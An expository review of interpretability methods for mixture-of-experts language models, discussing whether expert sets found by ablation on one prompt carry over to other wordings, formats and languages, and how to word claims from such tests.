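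The researchers also repeated the procedure on one dataset with 11 English versions of each question instead of 31 translations. Ablating the resulting experts turned 34.5% of GLM's correct answers and 18.2% of Qwen3's into wrong ones, compared with 50.1% and 34.5% for the experts found with translations. Set size doesn't explain the difference in Qwen3, because the two methods selected about the same number of experts per question (9.4 and 9.1). One reason may be that a model that answers one English version correctly usually answers the others correctly too, which leaves few failures for comparison. The two methods also found experts for different numbers of questions. Ablating the paraphrase sets on the translated questions would show whether both methods find the same experts.

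### Experts for a concept, chosen from a few words

Researchers can look for the experts for a concept such as religion with only a few words, even though the concept can come up in any number of prompts. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, ran words such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith" through Qwen3-30B-A3B and recorded which expert scored highest in each layer. The concept's "path" consisted of the expert that scored highest most often in each layer. They then did the opposite of an ablation, adding a fixed bonus to the router scores of the path's experts in layers 16 to 31 so that the model would use them on unrelated prompts.

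The path for religion carried over well from Chinese to English. The researchers built it from Chinese words and tested it on 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". English religious words became 7.1 times as likely as with a random path. For a second list of words, not used to build the path, the factor was 12.4. Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the model wasn't just repeating the words used to build the path. However, the probability of religious words was still below 1%, and the generated text hardly changed. Of nine concepts, only religion and money showed a strong effect.

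Promoting experts shows what they can do when the model is forced to use them. The bonus raised an expert's weight to about 0.96, while the top expert normally has a weight of about 0.42. To test whether the model needs such experts in ordinary use, Athmaram and colleagues removed one of them from one layer on new prompts where the router had selected it without the bonus. They used 64 fill-in-the-blank prompts per concept and compared the effect with that of removing a matched expert. The probability of religious words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than in the control, but this difference was not reliable, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.62 to a rise of 0.04. Clock times showed no reliable difference either, but the model already gave the right tokens a probability of 99.98%, which left almost no room for a selective drop.

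The researchers call this test inconclusive and suggest that the model may compensate for one missing expert. That is plausible, because Engmann and colleagues found that removing seven of the eight active experts from any tested layer of OLMoE raised the median prediction error by less than 0.02 nats. In the last layer, though, the error rose by at least 2.6 nats at the worst-affected 5% of positions. An average over 64 prompts could hide a few prompts for which one expert is indispensable. The religion result also has no native set for comparison, so it cannot count as a failed transfer.

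Single experts may matter more in other designs. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model with 8,192 very small experts, each with a single output vector. Replacing that vector in one "geographic" expert roughly halved the probability of geographic words on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts. But the replacement vector has its own effect on the model, so the damage may exceed what removal alone would cause.

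### One expert on new facts

Lu and colleagues did find a single expert that had an effect on facts they hadn't used to choose it. Their prompts were unfinished statements such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", and they measured how strongly the model preferred the true ending ("Virginia") to a false one ("Milan"). They used 128 facts to choose a layer and then an expert within it, considering only experts that were active on at least half of these facts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, they chose expert 69 in layer 44 (L44E069) and tested it on 128 other facts.

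The "rescue" is the increase in the logit difference between the true and the false ending when they restored one component after disrupting the model's recall with noise:

| What the researchers restored | Rescue on new facts |
|---|---|
| Whole output of layer 44 | +0.901 |
| Contribution of L44E069 | +0.463 |
| Contribution of L44E069, recorded on a different fact | −0.032 |

L44E069 accounts for 51.4% of the layer's effect, and its rescue was 0.400 higher than the average for other active experts in the layer. The shuffled-fact control rules out the possibility that just any output from this expert would have helped. The expert is useful for many facts, but its contribution differs from one fact to the next.

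However, L44E069 has a limited role. Restoring its contribution made the true ending more probable in 67% of cases but never made that ending the model's first choice. On average, it ranked about third among the active experts in its layer. The new facts also came from the same pool of sentence templates as the discovery facts, so the experiment tested new content more than new wording. It shows that L44E069 can restore part of a disrupted preference, but it doesn't show that the intact model would fail without this expert.

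In Mixtral-8x7B, the tested expert did worse than the other active experts. Together, the two experts the router selected for each fact did better than random pairs by 0.303. But that pair changes from fact to fact, so this result is not evidence that a fixed pair would carry over.

The expert L44E069 helps with many facts, although Bandarkar and colleagues found hardly any transfer between questions in a closely related version of the same model. Their method could not have selected this expert because it left out the last six layers, including layer 44.

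### From free text to multiple choice

Changing the format while keeping the subject is closer to the difference between prompts A and B. Zhou and colleagues selected neurons rather than whole experts, although the selected neurons cluster in a minority of experts. For each subject and format, they ranked the neurons by the size of their contribution on 64 documents, then set the top 10% in every layer to zero. This gave one medical set from free text generation and another from multiple-choice questions. They tested both on PubMedQA, a set of 500 yes/no/maybe questions about medical research.

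Because PubMedQA asks the model to choose from fixed answers, the multiple-choice set can serve as an approximate native set. The last column gives the generation set's transfer ratio, with the removal of 10% of neurons at random as the control:

| Model | Intact | Random set removed | Generation set removed | Multiple-choice set removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 69.2% | 62.8% | 36.0% | 41.8% | 1.28 |
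| Qwen3.5 | 65.4% | 60.2% | 52.8% | 52.2% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.6 | 76.4% | 76.4% | 63.4% | 38.4% | 0.34 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 53.4% | 52.4% | 48.6% | 42.8% | 0.40 |
| OLMoE | 60.6% | 60.2% | 49.4% | 44.2% | 0.68 |
| Qwen1.5 | 14.6% | 14.6% | 35.4% | 46.4% | none |

Some of these ratios are imprecise, since each score has a margin of about 4 points and removing the multiple-choice set lowers the scores of Qwen3.5 and GLM by only 8 to 10 points more than random removal does. A more serious problem is that Qwen1.5's score rose when the researchers removed medical neurons, because the ablation changed which answer the model preferred. The intact model answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, but "maybe" was correct for only 55. After the researchers removed the generation set, the model answered "no" to 481 questions, and after they removed the multiple-choice set, it mostly answered "yes" or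 "no". It got none of the 55 "maybe" questions right in either case.

Zhou and colleagues exclude Qwen1.5 from their conclusions for this reason. The same doubt applies to the other five models, because always answering "yes" would score 55.2%. Nine of their ten scores after targeted removal are lower than that, as is GLM's score before any ablation. Some of the apparent loss of medical knowledge may therefore be a change in which answer the models tend to give.

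C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions with four options, gives a clearer picture. Here the researchers removed neurons selected from Chinese text in the two formats:

| Model | Random set removed | Generation set removed | Multiple-choice set removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 80.9% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5 | 82.8% | 76.8% | 37.4% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.6 | 83.2% | 76.4% | 40.0% | 0.16 |
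| GLM-4.7-Flash | 64.5% | 46.3% | 27.4% | 0.49 |
| Qwen1.5 | 71.0% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 0.97 |
| OLMoE | 34.6% | 24.1% | 24.2% | 1.01 |

In Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, the generation set has less than a sixth of the multiple-choice set's effect, below the threshold of a quarter used for S_A. A set can thus lose most of its effect when the format changes, even if the language stays the same. The ratios near 1 in other models are less informative, because both sets reduced those models' scores almost to the 25% expected from guessing.

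The choice of neurons matters. Removing 10% of neurons at random lowered scores by at most 15.9 points on any task, whereas removing either mathematics set reduced the score on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, to about 1% or less in every model. But the researchers tested each ablated model only on tasks from the same subject as the removed set. Removing a set that disabled the model completely would also have reduced the GSM8K score to zero, so these experiments provide no evidence that the sets are specific to their subjects.

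### The same families on another corpus and another metric

Salomone and colleagues mainly studied selectivity in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters, 25 billion of them active for each token. They recorded its routing on a labelled collection of texts and defined six families of experts, one each for mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Each family consists of the 16 experts whose use rose most on the corresponding material. They preregistered the study, fixing the families and their supposed roles before ablating anything.

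They appear to have defined a family as 16 of the 128 expert numbers and masked the experts with those numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in relation to expert 30 in the next, so this method could miss a group whose experts have different numbers in different layers.

To count as a module, a family had to pass both the comparison with random sets and the one-third selectivity rule described earlier. Under a stricter version, both conditions also had to hold at the unfavourable ends of the 95% intervals. For languages, the deciding test used Wikipedia articles instead of the translated passages of an earlier test. The figures show the increase in prediction error in nats per token:

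| Family | Damage to own material | Random threshold | Worst damage elsewhere | Passes | Passes strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | yes | yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | yes | no |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | no | no |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | yes | no |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | no | no |
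| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | no | no |

Only the Arabic family passes both versions. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. The researchers first ran the ablations on a model compressed to 4 bits, then repeated them on the uncompressed model and found almost the same effect, 1.81 nats against a threshold of 0.69. Among the studies here, this is the best example of an expert set that keeps both its effect and its selectivity on new text. The researchers suggest that the router separates Arabic easily because its script and vocabulary are distinct. That can't be the whole explanation, since Chinese also has a distinct script and vocabulary and its family failed.

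The Spanish family was selective on the translated passages, but on Wikipedia text, removing it also harmed Arabic, almost exactly a third as much as Spanish. The family passed the basic test by 0.002 nats, but failed it by 0.015 nats in the uncompressed model. Its effect on Spanish remained large, so only its selectivity is in doubt.

Even that failure is uncertain, because the rule doesn't subtract the random control from damage elsewhere. Removing the Spanish family caused only 0.43 nats of damage to Arabic, below the 0.64-nat threshold for random damage, so general disturbance could account for all of it. Salomone and colleagues point out that the Spanish and Arabic families share two experts, but they did not test whether these caused the damage. Two random sets of 16 experts out of 128 would also share two on average.

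For mathematics, the result depends on the metric. Removing the family lowered the score on a sample of mathematics problems by 16 points and on general exam questions by 11, which is far from selective. When the researchers measured how well the model predicted the text of correct solutions, the removal hurt mathematics much more than general reasoning, and the family passed the basic test. They attribute the difference to reasoning that both kinds of task use, which matters when the model has to work out an answer itself. This may be right, but the mathematics sample had 25 problems, so a drop of 16 points is four problems.

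Code shows the reverse pattern. Removing the code family of experts left the score on 60 programming tasks unchanged but raised the error on the text of programming problems by 1.29 nats and on mathematical text by 0.62 nats. These experts evidently help the model process code, but 60 tasks are too few to establish whether it could write programs equally well without them.

Salomone and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and also that they ran each condition only once. As a check, they applied their routing analysis to Qwen3-30B-A3B and recovered the separation between language and task experts that earlier work had reported. They did not check a model known to have no such structure. They draw no conclusion about how common modules are in other models, and recommend testing any claimed module on a second corpus, with more than one metric and a strict statistical rule. Even the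 Arabic result gives no transfer ratio, because it lacks a native set chosen on Wikipedia.

### Reasoning behaviours across datasets

*Routes of Reasoning* uses the broadest data to find experts, with 330 reasoning traces from each of six datasets in mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and common sense. A language model labelled each segment of a trace as one of six behaviours, such as planning, carrying out a step or checking earlier work. For each behaviour, the researchers found the ten experts in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B whose use rose most above the dataset's average. They then used these experts' activity to rank segments from a different dataset.

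They scored the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a random segment with the behaviour ranks above a random segment without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The mean was 0.768 in layer 36, with 0.863 for checking earlier work and 0.631 for carrying out a step. Opening phrases such as "Wait" might have given the behaviour away, so they repeated the ranking without the first five tokens of each segment, and the AUC across datasets was still 0.722.

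*RA-MoE* (2026) reports similar stability across languages. In one model, the experts associated with GSM8K problems in English, Chinese and Spanish overlapped about 8.4 times as much as the experts for different tasks. Both findings show which experts the model uses, but not whether its performance depends on them. In Kimi-VL and Gemma-4, as in Qwen3-VL, Ge and colleagues found that removing every vision-exclusive expert did no more damage than removing random sets of experts.

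In *Routes of Reasoning*, the researchers promoted or suppressed experts associated with particular behaviours, for example by suppressing those linked to planning. Across four models and four benchmarks, this reduced the number of tokens written by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Applying the same change to random sets of equal size made the output longer in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, so the choice of experts mattered. But the researchers chose the experts for each benchmark using separate development problems for that benchmark. The results therefore show that a set works on new problems of the same kind, but not whether a set tuned on mathematics would also shorten answers about cryptography.

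## What does a failed transfer test show?

On prompt A, which contains bare sums, masking S_A lowered the model's score by 45 points more than masking random sets did. On prompt B, a word problem, the difference was 3 points. The result on prompt B contradicts the claim that the model needs S_A for addition on every prompt. It doesn't affect the claim about prompt A, which concerns only what the ablation did to bare sums.

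This reasoning assumes that the model really can handle prompt B without S_A, and that the test would have detected a dependence on S_A if there were one. Even if both are true, the model could still need S_A for most wordings. Researchers therefore have to work out how much to narrow the claim, and why the effect holds for some prompts but not others.

### How the claim narrows

| Claim: the model needs S_A for | Result that refutes it | Widest claim not yet refuted |
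|---|---|---|
| addition | S_A fails on a word problem, or on a column of figures with four answers to choose from | addition in the format of prompt A, an instruction followed by a bare sum |
| addition in this format | S_A fails on "Reply with just the sum: 47 + 25" | addition in the wording of prompt A |
| addition in this wording | S_A fails when a greeting precedes the sentence or a line break precedes the sum | addition on prompt A exactly as written |
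| addition on prompt A | the loss disappears on new sums in prompt A | none |

The failure on prompt B rules out the claim that S_A is the set of experts for addition in general, but it doesn't show that S_A is the set of experts for bare sums. Nobody has yet tested S_A on a second bare-sum wording, so the evidence supports only a claim about prompt A. To support anything wider, researchers need a success on another prompt.

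The results may not follow this order. If S_A failed on the paraphrase but worked on the column of figures, "format" would be the wrong description of the boundary. The researchers would have to look for something else the successful prompts share, such as where the numbers appear.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, derive the same limit from causal inference theory. One of their examples is a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing its activity at some point in the network changes how often it refuses, researchers may claim that the intervention changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal). The kind of ablation is also one of those conditions, so the claim about S_A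 should include the fact that the researchers masked the router scores.

### Ruling out a faulty test

Researchers should first make sure that there was an effect to transfer. They can check this with little extra work by running new sums through prompt A. If part of the 50-point loss was selection noise, the loss will shrink on the new sums even though the wording is the same.

A failed transfer is evidence against general damage, because if ablating S_A damaged the model in general, it should also hurt performance on prompt B. The damage could still be general within prompt A rather than specific to addition, for example if S_A processes the words of the instruction. A control task as hard as addition would reveal this.

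The test on prompt B may also have been unable to detect an effect. Comparing an interval for the transferred effect with a bound chosen in advance shows whether there were enough items, and the intact model's accuracy shows whether it was already near the floor. A ceiling is easier to overlook, because an ablation can greatly reduce a wide logit margin between the right answer and a wrong one without changing the model's answer. Measuring that margin reveals the loss. Prompt B has no such floor or ceiling, because masking S_B lowered accuracy there by 41 points more than masking random sets did.

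A transfer test can also fail because the new prompt doesn't elicit the behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from a study of how small models copy words from earlier in a prompt. In one variant, the model had to produce the word that came before a repeated sequence instead of the one that came after it. Accuracy was 0%, so there was no behaviour to find a circuit for.

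High accuracy doesn't completely rule out a flaw in prompt B. In a multiple-choice version, the right answer might be the only plausible number among the options, and the model could pick it without adding. Researchers can check this by deleting the addition problem and keeping the options. If the model still tends to choose the right number, the prompt is a poor test of addition.

### When other components make up for the loss

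An ablation shows whether a model can do without a component, but the model may normally use a component it can do without. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this problem to the definition of a cause behind most ablation studies, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. By this definition neither rock was the cause, because the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had been thrown.

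Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two causes and either would have been enough to produce it. In a neural network, this could happen if two neurons each push a third close to its maximum on their own. Removing just one of the two then changes little, so a search that removes one component at a time misses both.

In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The equivalent in a model is a backup component that contributes only after the main one is ablated, so researchers won't notice it before then.

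Either of two cases could explain the result on prompt B. S_A may contribute to the sum there, while the other experts contribute enough without it. Or the other experts may compensate only after the ablation. Masking makes the second case more likely, because it sends each token to the next-best experts.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much a model can compensate for an ablated layer. They ran a dense 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as a statement about which sport someone plays, and each time replaced one layer's output with its output on another prompt. They then compared how much the logit of the model's preferred answer changed (the total effect) with how much the layer adds to that logit if everything else stays the same (the direct effect). In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored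 about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from another attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late feed-forward layers that normally lower the preferred answer's logit and lowered it less after the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation for single attention heads in several families of models. They define it as

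$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, which is the study's most important finding for transfer tests. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction. An expert set could therefore have the same role on two prompts but cause a large loss on the first and a small loss on the second, because the model compensates better on the second.

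The sources of compensation also differ. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to the step that rescales the hidden state before the output, which involves no backup component. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined the indirect-object task after ablating the three heads that copy the right name to the output. Two heads that normally suppress copied names accounted for 39% of the compensation, and backup heads contributed to the rest by a different mechanism.

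Researchers can look for compensation on prompt B in several ways:

- They can zero the outputs of S_A instead of masking its router scores. If the loss becomes much larger, the replacements within each layer were making up for S_A, unless the change of scale did the damage.
- They can hold all later layers at the values they had in the intact model and ablate S_A again. A loss that appears only under this condition points to compensation. The absence of a loss means little for experts in early layers, which act mainly through the layers that the researchers have frozen.
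- They can mask S_A and S_B together. The two sets share 12 experts, so S_A adds 36 to S_B, and the right comparison is S_B plus 36 random experts from the same layers. If adding the rest of S_A does much more damage, S_A can serve as a backup for S_B.
- They can reverse the experiment by running prompt B with other numbers, restoring the outputs that S_A had with the original numbers, and checking whether the original answer gains.

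*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains the reasoning behind the reversed experiment with a component C that becomes active if either A or B is active. Disrupting A alone has no effect, since B still activates C, but when both are disrupted, restoring A alone is enough to activate C. If C instead needs both A and B, disrupting either one has an effect, but restoring only one does not. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses this contrast to classify connections. Those found only by disruption work jointly, those found only by restoration are substitutes for each other, and those found by both methods have additive effects.

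If masking S_A on prompt B has almost no effect but restoring it recovers much of the answer, S_A is probably one of several substitutes. Mueller recommends using both kinds of intervention for this reason. However, restoration shows what S_A can do in a disrupted model, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use.

Without such checks, researchers could blame any failed transfer on redundancy. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although there were examples of backup components. He writes that when several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so removing one causes a measurable loss. The 3-point loss on prompt B could be a small loss of this kind or noise.

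### Different components or a different mechanism?

Suppose the model does add on prompt B, S_B matters there, and nothing makes up for the loss of S_A. Then the model relies on other experts for word problems. Those experts might carry out the same computation as S_A, or the model might get the sum another way, such as by recalling it instead of working it out digit by digit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the strongest case against treating different components as different mechanisms. Each of their prompts is a sequence of unrelated words, with five words followed by a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the target word. They kept this pattern fixed and varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed all four.

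They searched for circuits in five dense Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their search method disables connections between components one at a time and leaves a connection out if the model's output hardly changes. With three samples of prompts for each condition, they found 75 circuits in all. The table uses the same measure of overlap as before.

| Parameters | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Share of a circuit found in all five conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
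|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.80 | 0.76 | 74% | 42% | 39% |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 51% | 92% | 90% |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 36% | 96% | 95% |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 39% | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 27% | 88% | 86% |

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits whose connections look specialized for one condition did almost as well on other conditions as on their own, a mismatch they call "phantom specialization". In every model, circuits from the same condition overlapped more than circuits from different ones, by a small but statistically reliable amount. In the largest model, only about a quarter of a circuit's connections appeared in all five conditions.

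Much of the variation came from the search itself. In the largest model, three searches within the same frequency band agreed on only 21% to 27% of the connections, but the resulting circuits performed equally well on each other's test prompts. When several connections can do the same job, the search keeps some and drops others, and the researchers suggest that slight differences between prompts determine which ones it keeps. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

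Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one circuit can explain a given behaviour. They listed all possible circuits in tiny networks trained on logical functions, and Bayat Makou and colleagues report that many different circuits reproduced the behaviour without error.

A test that always finds successful transfer would prove little, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small models on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue required the model to find a word's earlier occurrence and copy what followed it. The other required it to ignore the prompt and use a memorized table. Six models learned both rules, and a separate ablation showed that they used attention heads for copying and feed-forward layers for the table. Their circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on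 average and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 57.7% when they were transferred. The method can therefore detect a difference in mechanism, at least in models built to have one.

Another experiment replaced the hidden state at a prompt's last word with the state from a prompt in another frequency band, to check whether the model would then give the other prompt's answer. In the four larger models, it did so in at least 94% of cases, and equally often when both prompts came from the same band. But the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the answer is probably almost complete. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the result has the same form in all bands than of how the model obtained it.

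Two of the paper's figures should be read with caution. It reports that connections specific to one condition help other conditions 81% to 97% as much as their own. In each model, the gains behind this figure match the entire gap between the common core and the full circuit, although the paper states elsewhere that connections found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The figure therefore seems to include every connection outside the core, even those shared by three or four conditions, which will naturally help more than one. The accuracies in the table don't depend on this, but they are averages and hide a difference between directions of transfer. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the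 circuits for rare words.

A smaller replication tested 75 more circuits on subject-verb agreement. Circuits did better on their own frequency band than on others by only 0.2 to 1.9 points, and the difference was statistically significant in one of the five models. In four models, the difference between directions was the reverse of the one for copying, which fits the idea that this difference depended on circuit size.

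The evidence covers one family of dense models and two simple tasks. Only the frequency of the words changed, not the sentence pattern, which differs between prompts A and B. The method also treats a connection as the same at every position in the prompt, so it could miss differences between positions.

The paper gives a good reason not to infer different mechanisms from the low overlap between S_A and S_B. It does not explain the failed transfer, because the paper's circuits did transfer. Removing a circuit's connections reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than half a percent in the others, so the interchangeable connections lay outside a core that the model needed. If S_A and S_B were versions of one set that shared such a core, masking S_A should have done considerable damage on prompt B. The failed transfer suggests that S_A lacks something the model needs on that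 prompt.

Other studies also find that prompts with very different forms can share parts of a mechanism. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it. On average, the two styles shared 73% of the attention heads of a certain type, and these heads produced the same output in both. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models come to represent concepts such as toxicity, using 100 prompts for each concept. The traces differed from prompt to prompt, but the most predictive features appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as random features.

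Different prompts may use the same component for different computations. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and co-authors found that an attention head can keep its general role in the indirect-object task while carrying different signals in different sentence patterns. Ablating a whole expert can't reveal such a difference because it removes everything the expert does at once. Keeping whole components can also make a circuit look more complete than it is. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured accuracy of 12% to 62%, depending on the model, when they kept only the connections in the common core, and 51% to 99% when they kept every outgoing connection of the same components.

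Rai and colleagues treat failure in both directions as evidence that two circuits use separate mechanisms. It is weaker evidence for sets of experts, because a router could send the two prompts to different experts. S_A would then fail on prompt B, and S_B would fail on prompt A, even if both sets computed the sum in the same way.

A swap between the prompts would be more informative. The researchers could run prompt A with 47 + 25 and prompt B with 31 + 18, then replace what S_A contributes at the last token of prompt A with what S_B contributes at the last token of prompt B. If the answer moved from 72 towards 49, both sets would be supplying the same kind of information. They should try this separately in earlier layers, before the answer is complete. A failed swap would not show that the computations differ, because the same computation might represent its result differently in each prompt.

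### What each combination of results permits

In the following table, a set "works" on prompt B if masking it does more damage than masking random sets, by at least a threshold chosen in advance. Overlap is high if S_A and S_B share about as many experts as two sets found using separate halves of prompt A's items.

| S_A on prompt B | S_B on prompt B | Overlap | Claim permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
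| works | works | high | The model needs S_A on both prompts, and the method finds much the same experts from either one. |
| works | works | low | The model needs S_A on both prompts, but the method picks different experts depending on the prompt. |
| works | fails | high | The model needs S_A on both prompts. The few experts missing from S_B may be the important ones. |
| works | fails | low | The model needs S_A on both prompts, and the method works badly on prompt B. |
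| fails | works | high | The model doesn't need S_A on prompt B. The experts missing from S_A matter there, alone or in combination with the shared ones. |
| fails | works | low | The model doesn't need S_A on prompt B and relies on other experts there. Whether they use another mechanism is open. |
| fails | fails | high or low | The claim stays at prompt A, and prompt B provides no evidence about transfer. |

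S_A and S_B share 12 experts in the invented example, so it belongs in the row where S_A fails, S_B works and overlap is low, provided that two sets from prompt A share many more than 12. The row says "doesn't need" rather than the stronger "doesn't use" because other experts may have compensated for the ablated ones.

### How much a failure should change one's mind

How strongly a failure counts against a general set depends on how often a general set would fail the same test. Suppose that a researcher initially gives a probability of 0.6 to the idea that S_A is general, meaning that it works on most wordings of addition, and 0.4 to the idea that it is specific to prompt A. A specific set would fail on prompt B with a probability of 0.9, since it might happen to work there. If $q$ is the probability that a general set would fail, Bayes' rule gives

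$$P(\text{general} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.6\,q}{0.6\,q + 0.4 \times 0.9}$$

In a careful test, with enough items, a native set that works and a check for compensation, $q$ might be 0.15. A failure then lowers the probability that S_A is general from 0.60 to 0.09/0.45, or 0.20. In a careless test, $q$ might be 0.60, because a general set could easily fail if there were too few items or other experts compensated. A failure then lowers the probability only to 0.36/0.72, or 0.50. At $q = 0.90$, a failure would leave the probability at 0.60.

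If the two failures are independent, a second failure on another prompt would lower the probability to 0.04 with the careful test and to 0.40 with the careless one. But if masking leads other experts to compensate on every prompt, a general set that fails once will probably fail again, so a second failure adds much less evidence. In that case, improving the test would help more than adding prompts.

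### Why a success has limits too

The same calculation applies to a success. With the careful test, a general set works on prompt B with probability 0.85 and a specific set with probability 0.10, so a success raises the probability that S_A is general from 0.60 to 0.93. But suppose the researchers had used a near-copy of prompt A with a full stop instead of the colon. A set specific to prompt A's wording would probably work there too, say with probability 0.80, so a success would raise the probability that S_A is general only to 0.61.

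The variation between prompts explains why. If the effects of paraphrase, format and language are independent, the variance $\tau^2$ of the ablation's effect across prompts is a sum:

$$\tau^2 = \tau^2_{\text{paraphrase}} + \tau^2_{\text{format}} + \tau^2_{\text{language}}$$

With ten English paraphrases of a bare sum, researchers can estimate only the paraphrase term. All ten share one format and one language, so any effect of format or language is the same in each result, and the researchers can't separate it from the average. Success on all ten supports the claim that the model needs S_A for bare sums in English, but it doesn't show what S_A does in a word problem.

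The copying study found a successful transfer with this kind of limit. Its circuits carried over from common to rare words. In a single model, they also carried over when the researchers removed the ten words in the middle. For prompts with two worked examples before the task, the researchers measured only the accuracy of the intact models, because searching for circuits in such long prompts would have taken too much computing time. It is unknown whether the circuits carry over to these prompts.

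A set that transfers along each of two axes separately may still fail when both change at once. S_A could work on bare sums in German and on word problems in English but fail on word problems in German, if the model translates the story before it adds. A large loss on a new prompt also doesn't mean that the set has kept its selectivity, and the Spanish experts in Command A+ are a counterexample. Mueller advises researchers to test their findings on held-out prompts that differ from the discovery prompts in controlled ways. Researchers can then state which differences the effect held across.

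## When is a single prompt enough, and how should the claim be worded?

Masking S_A lowers accuracy on prompt A by 50 points, regardless of its effect on other prompts. That result is enough for some conclusions, provided that the loss also occurs on new sums and exceeds the loss from masking random sets.

A single prompt is enough to show that something exists. Prompt A proves, for example, that this model contains 48 experts whose removal can hurt addition far more than copying. It also refutes any theory that rules this out, such as the idea that load balancing spreads every task so evenly that no 3% of the experts matters more than any other 3%. Failed transfer tests rely on the same logic. Prompt B is also a single prompt, and it refutes the claim that addition depends on S_A in every wording. A critic who rejected all single-prompt evidence would have to reject that result too.

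Researchers may also want to explain one particular output. If a model gave a customer the wrong total, investigators would want to know what went wrong in that conversation, not how the same experts behave elsewhere. An average over many sums can't show whether a particular sum depends on S_A. With S_A masked, the model still gets 40 of every 100 sums right. At most 10 of those can be sums it got wrong before, so at least 30 of its 90 original successes don't depend on S_A. To find out whether 47 + 25 does, researchers have to run that sum with and without the set. Joshi and colleagues class this as a counterfactual claim, which must also specify what stays fixed during the intervention and holds only for that one run of the model.

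### The defence of single cases in psychology

Psychologists have debated the same issue because many of their experiments take place in artificial settings. In *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), Douglas Mook objected to routinely criticizing such experiments for being unlike real life. He argued that researchers often don't intend to generalize from the laboratory. They may be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or showing that something can occur, even if it rarely does. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1982), in *The Concept of External Validity*, similarly concluded that theoretical research makes progress even if not every study tries to maximize external validity, the extent to which its results hold in other settings.

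By this reasoning, researchers can make prompt A as unnatural as they like if they use it to test a theory of routing. If the theory passes the test, it may predict what happens on word problems, and any general claim would then be based on the theory.

The main reply to Mook is that an effect may be specific to the setting that produced it. Mitchell (2012) raises this possibility for some effects found with particular laboratory designs. Even *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), which answers critics of laboratory experiments, treats generalization as an empirical question. Mook's argument therefore supports a paper that reports what can happen on prompt A, but not one that calls S_A "the addition experts", because that name generalizes beyond prompt A.

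In 1986 the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza went further, arguing that researchers who want to learn about normal cognition from brain damage should study patients one at a time. Nobody knows in advance which mental process an injury has disrupted, since the tests are supposed to reveal it. Patients with the same diagnosis may have lost different abilities, so their average score may describe none of them. Caramazza treated each patient as a separate test of a theory of the normal mind, and the theory has to account for every patient. Critics attacked his assumption that healthy minds are all organized in the same way. A patient whose mind was unusual before the injury would mislead researchers, who couldn't detect the problem from a single case.

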